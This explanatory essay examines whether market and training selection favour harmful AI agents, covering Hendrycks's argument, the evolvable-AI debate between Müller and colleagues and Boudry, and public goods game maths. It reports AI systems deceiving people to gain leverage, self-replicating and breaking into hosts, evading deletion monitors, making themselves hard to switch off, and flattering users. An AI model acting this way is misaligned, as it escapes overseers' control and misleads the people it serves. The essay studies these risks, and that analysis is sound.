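# Selection pressures on populations of AI agents serving competing principals

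## Agents, principals and the conditions for selection

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for somebody. It may book, buy, write code, send messages or call other programs, often without a person approving each step. Many people and firms with conflicting interests now run such agents. These people and firms keep and copy the versions that serve them well and drop the rest, and developers train the next versions on what worked. Over time some kinds of agent become common and others disappear. It is an open question whether this process favours agents that do well for their own side by making everybody else worse off.

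In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with limited capacity. (LLMs are large language models, which underlie most current agents.) An assistant that sends requests as fast as the service will accept them finishes its user's job sooner than if it held back, but if too many assistants do this, the service throttles its traffic and everyone waits longer. The assistants do not know one another and have no channel for agreeing on fair use. They also act too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so a user really controls only the policy, the general instruction under which the assistant works.

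An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Here each user is a principal, and the users together are *the collective*, meaning all the principals whose agents interact. Harm can also reach *outsiders*, people who are affected by the agents' interactions but not represented by any of those agents. For example, someone who uses the same service by hand through an ordinary web page has no assistant in the contest but waits along with everybody else. Willis and colleagues mention a similar contest that has already harmed outsiders, in which crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, competed to collect training data for language models and knocked some small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that resembled a deliberate attack.

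Situations like the shared service are *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. To *cooperate* is to give something up to benefit others in the group, and to *defect* is to benefit from others' restraint without giving anything up. An assistant that limits its requests is therefore cooperating, and one that sends them as fast as it can is defecting. Neither term implies a moral judgment, since a defecting assistant may be doing exactly what its user asked for.

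### The dilemma in numbers

A simple game has the same structure. Each agent in a group either cooperates, at a cost c = 1, or defects, at no cost. Every member of the group, defectors included, then receives b = 3 times the fraction of members who cooperated. With k cooperators in a group of n, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: 3k/n − 1
- defector: 3k/n

If all members of a group of ten cooperate, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If one switches to defecting, it gets 3 × 9/10 = 2.7, a gain of 0.7. The other nine get 1.7 each, a loss of 0.3 each or 2.7 combined, so the group's total falls from 20 to 18.

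An agent that switches to defecting gains 0.7 whatever the others do, because it saves 1 and loses 3/10, its share of the benefit it would have produced. Each of the ten agents therefore does best by defecting. If all ten defect, they get nothing, whereas they would get 2 each if all ten cooperated.

In a group of n agents, an agent gains 1 − 3/n by defecting, which is positive only when the group has more than three members. A pair faces no dilemma, since a cooperator contributes 1 and gets 1.5 back. In a group of a thousand, the gain from defecting is 0.997, and cooperating does practically nothing for the agent's own principal.

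The example above is the public goods game of experimental economics, with a multiplier of 3. Willis and colleagues also use this game, with a multiplier of 2. Real services respond less smoothly to use. Below the service's limit, heavy use by one assistant doesn't affect the others, but near the limit a single extra heavy user might cause the service to throttle everyone. Willis and colleagues have a separate game with such a threshold, in which a player who does not contribute keeps 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player whose contribution would just complete the half does better to contribute, by 2 to 1. In the public goods game, by contrast, no player in a group larger than three does better by showing restraint, whatever the others do, so the game is a fairly harsh test of whether cooperation can survive.

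### What selection requires

A payoff table describes what happens in one round. For the population to change, success has to feed back into what is common. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

1. **Variation.** Members of the population differ in some trait.
2. **Differential fitness.** Members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of copies.
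3. **Heredity.** Copies resemble their originals in that trait more than they resemble the population at large.

None of the listed conditions refers to genes, and neither does the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The conditions can therefore apply to AI agents if versions of those agents vary and spread. A *variant* is a version of an agent (a prompt, a set of tools, a trained model) that people can copy and that can differ from other versions. Its *fitness* is the rate at which people copy, keep or adopt it.

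Competition alone does not meet the conditions for selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist among systems that cannot adapt. Ten assistants that cannot change could compete over a service for years, and the mix of assistants would stay the same.

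Heredity needs the most care of the three conditions. Agents vary widely, and some obviously spread faster than others, but people must also copy the trait that produced the success. Suppose a user hears that a friend's assistant is quick and installs the same model, but without the friend's instruction to send requests as fast as possible. The model has then spread without the aggressive behaviour. In the simulation behind the shared-service case, users copy a peer's model and general attitude but never the exact strategy, so heredity there is real but imperfect.

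People can copy several different things, at very different speeds. The times below are orders of magnitude.

| What spreads | Who does the copying | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing text instructions that the model reads before the user's request | Users and developers, by pasting text; also programs that rewrite and test prompts automatically | Minutes to days |
| Tools and scaffold: the program around the model that calls it repeatedly, connects it to other software and retries failed steps | Developers, by installing or updating a package | Hours to weeks |
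| Trained weights: the numbers inside a model that fix how it responds | The developer, by running more instances and building successors; anyone at all, if the weights are public | Seconds for another instance, weeks or months for a new model |
| A model's market share | Users and business buyers, by signing up or switching | Weeks to years |
| A firm and its way of using agents | Investors who fund it, and rivals who imitate it or buy it | Years |

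The items in the top rows change much faster than anything in biology. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can rewrite and recombine an agent's software parts almost at will, and that changes to prompts and to the structures around them can alter behaviour faster still. These changes can also go unnoticed. A developer who installs a popular scaffold for its file handling also gets its rule for what to do when a service is busy, probably without reading it, so the rule spreads because the scaffold handles files well.

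In the lower rows of the table, there is less variation to select from. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the requests that AI agents made to websites in October 2026, according to a count by the security company HUMAN. Meta's agent, Muse, accounted for 59% and a smaller rival, Comet, for 3.6%. These shares result from many adoptions, but they also mean that a policy change at one company can alter most of the population overnight, which looks more like selective breeding than natural selection.

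### Running selection on the game

The standard tool for following such a process is the replicator equation, which the chemist Peter Schuster and the mathematician Karl Sigmund named in 1983. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) describes the idea behind it as imitation, in which agents play repeatedly and others copy the strategies that earned more, so better strategies gradually displace worse ones. In a very large population, each strategy's share changes smoothly over time.

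Let x be the fraction of cooperators. Their share grows in proportion to how far their payoff exceeds the population's average:

dx/dt = x × (payoff of cooperators − average payoff)

The average is x times the cooperators' payoff plus (1 − x) times the defectors' payoff. Substituting that in and tidying up gives the usual form:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors)

The equation reflects all three of Lewontin's conditions. The factor x(1 − x) measures variation, which is largest when the population is split evenly and zero when all agents behave alike. The last bracket is differential fitness. Heredity comes from the assumption that any agent that copies a cooperator becomes one.

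Now put in the game, with large groups that form at random. Everybody receives about 3x, and cooperators pay 1 on top, so the bracket equals −1 whatever x is:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)

If 90% of the agents cooperate at the start, 77% still do after one unit of time, 55% after two, 31% after three and 6% after five. The average payoff in this game is twice the fraction of cooperators, so it falls by about 94%, from 1.8 to about 0.11, even though each agent that switched did better by switching at the time. Starting with more cooperators only delays the decline. From 99%, the share of cooperators takes 4.6 units of time to fall to 50%.

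Smaller groups slow the decline but don't change where it ends. With random groups of ten, a cooperator gets back 0.3 of what it gives up, so the payoff gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and the decline takes about 1.4 times as long.

This conclusion depends heavily on three assumptions. One is random mixing. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, also finds that defectors always have the advantage in well-mixed populations, but adds that cooperation can become stable if cooperators tend to interact with one another.

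Another assumption is that agents with higher payoffs are copied more. But people also choose products out of habit, by brand, or because switching is a nuisance, and Willis and colleagues concede that their model of imitation leaves out these factors.

The equation also does not specify whether a unit of time is a day or a decade. Hammond and colleagues call the relevant quantity the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly agents take up the successful behaviour of their peers, or how quickly users and developers adopt and discard agents. The unit might be days for prompts, but for firms it could be long enough for a regulator to notice the change.

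### Market selection and training selection

Two processes can make aggressive assistants more common. In *market selection*, the mix of variants changes because users, buyers or firms keep some and drop others. For example, users of the shared service switch to an aggressive assistant because they hear that it finishes sooner. That assistant then has more users, even though no assistant has changed its behaviour.

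In *training selection*, an agent's own behaviour changes because training reinforces what scored well. A developer runs an assistant through thousands of practice tasks, scores it on how quickly it finishes, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is usually done by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that improves the score. After the next update, the same assistant sends more requests, even though nobody has switched products. If the practice service never slows down under load, the score does not penalise the extra requests.

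Hammond and colleagues liken gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. On this analogy, Lewontin's conditions apply directly to market selection but only loosely to training, because the variants competing in training are possible behaviours of one model. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues considered gradient descent the most salient pressure on the strongest systems, but thought that users and developers replacing systems after release could matter more later.

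The practical difference between training and market selection is who can intervene. A developer who notices that an assistant overloads services can add a penalty to the training score. No one has equivalent control over the market, where selection depends on what millions of separate customers prefer. The two also influence each other. A firm that loses customers to a quicker rival has a reason to train for speed, so customers' preferences in effect determine the training target.

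### Selection without a motive

Selection does not require agents to have goals. If an assistant instructed to "retry at once" gets its user served first, people will copy the instruction and the aggressive behaviour will spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) warns that if deceptive strategies keep out-earning cooperative ones, deployed agents might drift towards exploitation "regardless of their initial objectives".

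Software without any goals can already overload a shared service. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (Fedorov, 2026) describes an outage on 17 August 2026 at GitHub, where much of the world's software is written and stored. According to the newsletter Main Branch, a weaker source than GitHub itself, a bug in a popular code editor prolonged part of the outage by hours. Each failed request triggered many new ones, and traffic to one service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. The behaviour was a mistake that nobody had selected for, but every copy of the editor had it, and each copy sent requests only to connect its own user.

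A well-behaved agent does not solve the problem either. Much work on AI safety aims at *alignment*, which means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Hammond and colleagues observe that aligning each agent with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Suppose all ten assistants in the game are perfectly loyal and each works out which action serves its user better. Each defects, because defecting gains its user 0.7, and all ten users end up with 0.

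Every one of those users would have preferred all the assistants to hold back. Ten assistants that did not optimise their request rates would have served them all better. But each user can instruct only one assistant, and telling it to hold back leaves that user 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. Selection makes matters worse, because users who ask for restraint out of public spirit visibly do worse than their neighbours, and others imitate the neighbours.

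Social dilemmas arise where agents draw on a shared resource, such as a service's capacity, a reviewer's attention or a limited stock of appointments. Much of what agents do does not involve this kind of conflict. An assistant that translates a letter more accurately helps its user without harming anyone else, so selection for accurate translation is progress.

Agents now do this on the largest scale in software development. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to software) opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Many of these proposals wait for someone's time and for the same machines. Agents make far fewer consumer purchases. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb each attribute only hundreds of transactions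 to agents, according to *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI agents* (TechSpot, 2026).

Views on where this leads fall into three broad groups. Some people expect selection to favour harmful agents, because the agents that take the most for their principals will spread fastest and no single party can stop the copying. Others expect human choice to keep selection benign, because people decide what to copy, train and forbid, and can reject harmful agents. Others think selection can go either way depending on how the population is structured, and above all on whether cooperators mostly deal with other cooperators.

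## The argument that selection will favour harmful agents

The best-known case for expecting harmful agents to win out comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concludes that evolution could give "the most influential future AI agents" selfish tendencies. Four premises lead to this conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
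2. Competition between firms, and between militaries, decides which AI systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature may not protect humans from AI systems.

### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks takes heredity to mean only that each version resembles the one before, which makes Lewontin's conditions easy to meet. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developer reuses an earlier model's architecture, data or training environments. Agents vary because individuals, companies and armies want different things from them.

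The argument depends mainly on how strong selection is. Hendrycks (2024), in the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, calls the argument a matter of degree and expects strong selection because competition and variation are both likely to be high. High variation is doubtful for models, since two companies send most agent traffic, but more convincing for prompts and tools.

To show how competition could set the criteria, Hendrycks compares a company that tells its agent never to break the law with a rival that tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding one has, plus some illegal ones, so it should do at least as well if it judges the risks correctly. How much better it does depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule gains a firm $10,000 and regulators catch 1% of violations, the fine has to exceed $1 million for obeying the rule to be more profitable.

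Hendrycks also gives historical examples. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then turned out to have abilities their developers had not planned. Each time, developers gave up some transparency to get better performance. This is decent evidence that competition can select against a property people value, but it isn't evidence that competition selects for selfishness, since AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue.

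The premise about selfishness rests on examples from biology. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for sparing them would become less common. The lion needs no ill will, and Hendrycks likewise uses "selfish" for AI behaviour that spreads the system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. If a firm runs two equally useful systems, one easy to switch off and the other deeply embedded in its daily operations, it will probably switch off the easy one when it cuts costs. If buyers can't tell the difference, a system that merely looks useful can also spread as well as one that is useful.

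This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish those systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. By the first standard, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers is selfish too. Defining selfishness this broadly makes the premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because a world full of "selfish" systems might just be a heavily automated one.

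Nature also contains plenty of altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. Hendrycks therefore goes through the mechanisms that could produce such behaviour and asks whether each would extend to humans:

- **Reciprocity.** Animals and people help those who may repay them, or help in order to gain a good reputation. Once AI systems are far more capable than humans, humans will have little to offer in return.
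- **Kin selection.** Selection can favour helping others who are likely to carry the same heritable trait. Humans have more in common with cows than with AI systems, so kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another.
- **Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete groups whose members don't. But a group of AI systems gains nothing by including humans who add nothing to it, and competition between groups encourages hostility to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.
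- **Moral reasoning.** More intelligent systems might also be more moral. For that to protect humans, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to act on them.

These are reasons to doubt that AI systems would be kind to humans, but much weaker reasons to doubt that agents serving different people would cooperate with one another. Hendrycks thinks that reciprocity could well emerge among AI systems and that kinship would make them favour their own kind. On the shared online service, that could be good for the users, because assistants that returned favours could take turns instead of flooding it, though the person using the service by hand might still lose out.

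Hendrycks also says that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. Without such coordination, he expects selection to work fast, because it depends on the number of generations and a new version of an AI system might take minutes to produce.

### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and distinguish two scenarios by who controls reproduction.

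In a *breeder* scenario, humans decide what counts as success and which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle. A developer who generates a thousand prompts, tests them and keeps the best ten is a breeder. In an *ecosystem* scenario, systems copy themselves or spread through an open environment, and whatever survives there becomes common. The three write that even very simple systems that replicate selfishly in such an environment reliably develop "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

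In a well-known case, parasites evolved in Tierra, a simple system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves and competed for space and processing time. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. They spread because they took less time to copy.

There are reasons to expect AI systems to evolve faster than animals or plants. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains, they can pass on what they have learned, and they can improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. For example, an assistant that discovers when a service resets its request limits could write this into the instructions for every later copy, whereas a bird that learns where to find food can't pass this on through its genes.

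Useful traits can also spread between unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages. A language model might similarly work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides it.

The three researchers want human control over reproduction to be complete, because partial control can favour programs that evade it. Suppose a population starts with a million copies of a program. In each cycle, every copy makes ten new ones and then stops running, and a monitor deletes 95% of the new copies. Each program leaves half a successor on average, so the population halves every cycle. If the starting population also includes one variant that is harder to detect, and the monitor deletes only 85% of its copies, that variant leaves 1.5 successors on average.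 After 20 cycles, the expected numbers are about one ordinary program and 3,300 evasive ones.

The monitor has selected for evasion by removing everything it could catch. In this example, deleting more than 90% of every variant's copies would make them all die out. But if each program made a thousand copies per cycle, the monitor would need to delete more than 99.9%. Faster copying lets a variant survive with a smaller share of its copies escaping deletion.

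Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. An agent that fails badly once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests in a trial of that size. If people then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail badly about 100 times daily. The three also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it, so breeders who want useful systems may breed less controllable ones.

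They use this to explain how the breeder scenario could lead to the ecosystem scenario. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it become able to replicate with heritable variation. They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into host computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but uncontrolled evolution would need the ability to self-replicate.

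The argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a critical response, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes a passage in which the three suggest that a threshold of complexity, beyond which evolution could keep producing more complex systems, may matter more than human-level intelligence. They don't say in that passage how anyone would recognise the threshold, and it is also unclear how to recognise the boundary between breeding and open evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeding and open evolution but argue that regulators can't use it without measurable criteria for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

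The boundary is blurred for the assistants on the shared service. Each user chooses an assistant as a breeder would, but nobody selects assistants for keeping the service usable. People therefore control each choice without controlling the overall result.

As remedies, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, handling model variants like genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and escape from control give no advantage. Hendrycks proposes better training objectives, internal checks that work like a conscience, and institutions in which regulators or coalitions of AI systems restrain harmful systems.

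### Loyal agents with rival principals

Hendrycks, like Müller and colleagues, worries mostly about AI systems that gain at the expense of humans in general. Hammond and colleagues provide parts of a similar argument about agents that stay loyal to rival users. In that version, selection across the population changes how agents treat everyone except their own users.

Proponents of this argument think it plausible that competition gave humans some of their tendencies towards aggression, dishonesty and spite, and that competitive training could do the same to AI systems. The risk is greatest where people select agents on *relative performance*, meaning how well an agent does compared with others, because an agent can then succeed by making the others do worse.

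In the public goods game from the previous section, a group of two normally faces no dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each gets 2. If one defects, it gets 1.5 and its partner gets 0.5. Defecting leaves the defector's principal 0.5 worse off, but it also puts the defector 1 ahead of its partner. If a firm tests agents in pairs and keeps whichever scores higher, it will keep the defector, even though that agent would have done better for its principal by cooperating.

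The result changes if the firm compares each agent with the whole population, even though the game and the agents stay the same. With random pairing in a large population, a cooperator earns 0.5 more on average than a defector, so copying the highest earners spreads cooperation. Head-to-head tests and league tables with few entrants therefore carry a risk of spreading defection that is easy to miss.

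Selection can also act on harsh tendencies that agents have from the start. Models learn from human text and feedback, and Hammond and colleagues note that models can pick up human biases this way. One that could worsen conflict is the fixed-pie bias, the assumption that anything one side gains in a negotiation the other must lose. Some harshness is useful, though, because cooperation often depends on someone being willing to punish defectors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that carefully measured penalties would do this better than a vengeful temperament.

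Competition can build up abilities as well as dispositions. When agents repeatedly exploit one another's weaknesses, each has to fix its own and find new ones in the others. Hammond and colleagues describe one experiment in which agents playing hide and seek learned to use tools and coordinate, and another in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Abilities like these are not harmful in themselves, but selection can favour manipulation only if some agents are capable of it.

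Hammond and colleagues present all this as a risk that needs study. They do not claim to have observed market selection making deployed agents harsher. In the early simulations they cite, some language models sustained cooperation under selection while others did not.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that selection favours harmful agents may mean any of three things.

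| Claim | What would happen | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become selfish | Variants spread by protecting or promoting themselves, even against their own principals | Variants that resist replacement, or mislead their principals, outlast equally useful ones |
| Agents become harsher for their principals | Variants spread by taking more from others and passing the gains to their principals | Variants that take more from others win more users or higher training scores, and become more common as a result |
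| The collective suffers | Principals as a whole end up worse off | Total results for all principals fall as the mix of agents changes, compared with what a different mix would have achieved |

Each of these can happen without the others. An assistant that flatters its user and makes itself hard to cancel is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it may not affect other agents' users. Two agents negotiating the price of a used car can both become harsher without leaving the buyer and seller worse off overall, as long as they still agree on a sale and don't waste too much time. If a thousand polite assistants all try to book at nine o'clock because they run on the same model, they can overload a booking system even though none of them is selfish or harsh.

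Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another. Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves without permission are relevant to selfishness and loss of control, but provide little evidence about whether shopping assistants will bargain more ruthlessly next year. A fall in the users' combined payoff would show that the collective had suffered, but a software bug or a surge in demand could also cause it. To attribute the fall to selection, researchers would also have to show that the harmful variants spread because of what they did to others.

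When agents serve rival principals, the first claim to test is that selection makes the agents harsher on their principals' behalf. Whether this harms the collective is a separate question, which depends on how much the others lose for each unit that one principal gains. Selfishness is the least relevant issue here. Ramsey and Tao (2026, *Philosophy of Science*) argue that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous, and the shared service example fits that view. An assistant that floods the service passes everything it gains to its user, and the more faithfully it does so, the more reason other users have to copy it.

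## The argument that human choice keeps selection benign

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants get copied. If people decide, they can choose obedient systems and discard ruthless ones. Boudry and Friederich use dog breeding as an example against Hendrycks, since only some dogs reproduce, yet many of those that do are gentle.

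### How Darwinian a population is

Boudry and Friederich start from a framework in a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places populations along several dimensions, so that some are clear cases of Darwinian selection and others marginal, instead of asking whether each meets the conditions for natural selection. A review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012), lists five dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the assistants that share an online service.

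| Dimension | What it measures | Assistants on the shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | How closely copies resemble their originals | High if a user pastes a friend's instructions, low if the user only installs the same model |
| Abundance of variation | How much members differ | High for instructions, low for models |
| Competitive interaction | How far one member's success comes at the expense of others | Almost none while the service has spare capacity, strong near its limit |
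| Continuity | Whether a small change in a trait makes only a small change in fitness | Often low, since one edited line can turn a patient assistant into one that floods the service |
| Dependence on intrinsic character | Whether success comes from a member's own features, such as long limbs, or from accidents, such as lightning | Mixed, since speed matters but so do brands and default settings |

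Boudry and Friederich consider AI a marginal case for further reasons. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can replace a whole design at once because they partly understand what a change will do. Above all, intelligent people guide the process by proposing variations and choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, since even random variation can produce good results if someone sensible chooses which variations to keep.

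A marginal case of Darwinian selection isn't necessarily safe. If companies copy one another's ideas, a trick for getting ahead of other users will spread too, and sooner than if each company had to discover it. It is also hard to place a population exactly on these dimensions. O'Connor imagines two populations with the same average continuity. In one, continuity is moderate everywhere. In the other, half of the possible changes make no difference and the other half have erratic effects. Selection would work quite differently in the two, so "less Darwinian" is a rough description, and the argument has to rest on who does the selecting.

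### The domestication analogy

Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals, meaning animals whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Many dog breeders wanted meekness and obedience, and dogs that attacked people were often killed or kept from breeding. AI systems are more like dogs, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

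Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both kinds meet Lewontin's conditions. But Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals such as lions, which people did not selectively breed, so it can't establish what happens when people do the selecting.

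Domestication was often unplanned, though. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a study of Darwin's work, reports that he gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in the history of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute the usual assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. Users of the shared service also practice unconscious selection. They choose assistants for speed, which leads to flooding because the fastest assistants flood the service.

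Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection could make AI systems as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if the systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision. But they add that systems intelligent enough to plan their own successors might also escape blind selection, because such systems would choose their successors with foresight.

### Markets that reward safety

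Companies that want docile systems might still have to abandon them if less scrupulous rivals are winning customers. Boudry and Friederich respond by citing two technologies that became safer while their makers competed.

Airlines compete partly on safety. Passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous, so airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Better engineering also made flying safer, as did national and international regulation.

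Measures of nuclear safety, such as the estimated frequency of core damage, improved over the decades, although early critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, and some analysts think the safety rules have become too strict.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition does not have to erode safety if consumers' preferences, regulation and liability law penalise unsafe products. Two successes are enough to support that modest claim, but they do not show how often these conditions hold.

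They also discuss two ways AI differs from these technologies. First, AI has far more uses. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose AI system. Second, engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand the inside of a neural network.

Boudry and Friederich accept that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but they don't see why either would favour selfishness. Wide use should lead to many kinds of testing, and breeders managed for millennia without knowing anything about genes. Breeders sometimes got nasty surprises, as when dormant genes became active again and made new varieties of potato poisonous. Selecting agents carries a similar risk, because people who select for visible traits can also get a harmful one that they didn't look for.

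### The buyer and everyone else

Passengers who choose a safe airline protect people on the ground as well as themselves, because a crash can harm both. Cars, which Boudry and Friederich also mention, support the argument less well. Buyers want a car that protects the people inside it, and manufacturers can provide that by making the car heavier, which makes a collision worse for people in a lighter one.

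Households that use nuclear power can't tell which reactor their electricity came from, and the people most at risk live near the plant. Those people depend on regulators for their safety because the average customer can't reward a safer plant. Consumer choice alone protects third parties only when the product that is best for the buyer is also safe for third parties.

Users with rival interests are more like the car buyers. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". People bred some fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals or anyone but their owner, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely. A user who wants an agent that bargains ruthlessly, or gets to the front of every queue, exerts the same kind of selection on a small scale.

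Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that separate decisions in a market can add up to an outcome nobody intended. They doubt that this outcome would include selfish, power-hungry systems, but their reasons don't apply to agents that stay loyal while harming one another's users. The ten users in the public goods game have complete control over their assistants and still end up with nothing. Similarly, poultry breeders who selected the hens that individually laid the most eggs got aggressive hens.

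Users might also care about one another, and a modest amount of concern would be enough to make them prefer cooperating assistants. In the public goods game, a user gains 0.7 by defecting, and the other nine lose 2.7 in total. Since 0.26 × 2.7 is about 0.7, a user would prefer a cooperating assistant if they gave other people's losses more than about 26% of the weight they gave their own. In very large groups, this threshold rises only to a third.

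Moderate consideration for others would therefore solve this dilemma if users knew how much their assistants harmed other people. They might well not know, because they can't see that harm in their own results. Considerate users would also have to accept doing worse than users who didn't care.

### The dispute with Müller and colleagues

In 2026 Boudry published a condensed version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", responding to Müller and colleagues' warning about evolvable AI. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and want restrictions on self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close AI is to evolving uncontrollably and how much protection breeding gives in the meantime.

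Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide what spreads. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may select for engagement, and attackers for offensive ability.

Boudry replies that this world has many breeders, which is different from having none. Medieval crop varieties came from countless separate decisions without any central programme. Breeders with different tastes also produced many kinds of dog, so having many selectors could make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. Boudry concedes that some breeders will want harmful things, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive, but attributes that harm to the pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution.

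The cause of the harm makes little difference to people harmed by other people's agents. Tobacco companies' complete control over which cigarettes they made did not protect smokers, let alone the people around them. The point about diversity is more reassuring, but it has limits in a social dilemma, because users who otherwise disagree may all want to be served first.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens human control. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could erode that control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That comparison seems weak for agents. A chess program can only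 choose moves, whereas an agent that writes code and uses passwords may be able to get round a restriction, and may complete more tasks by doing so.

Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July 2026, calling the threat "too grave to be left to intuition". They rely heavily on the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental damage. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

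Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle accounts for the dangers of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

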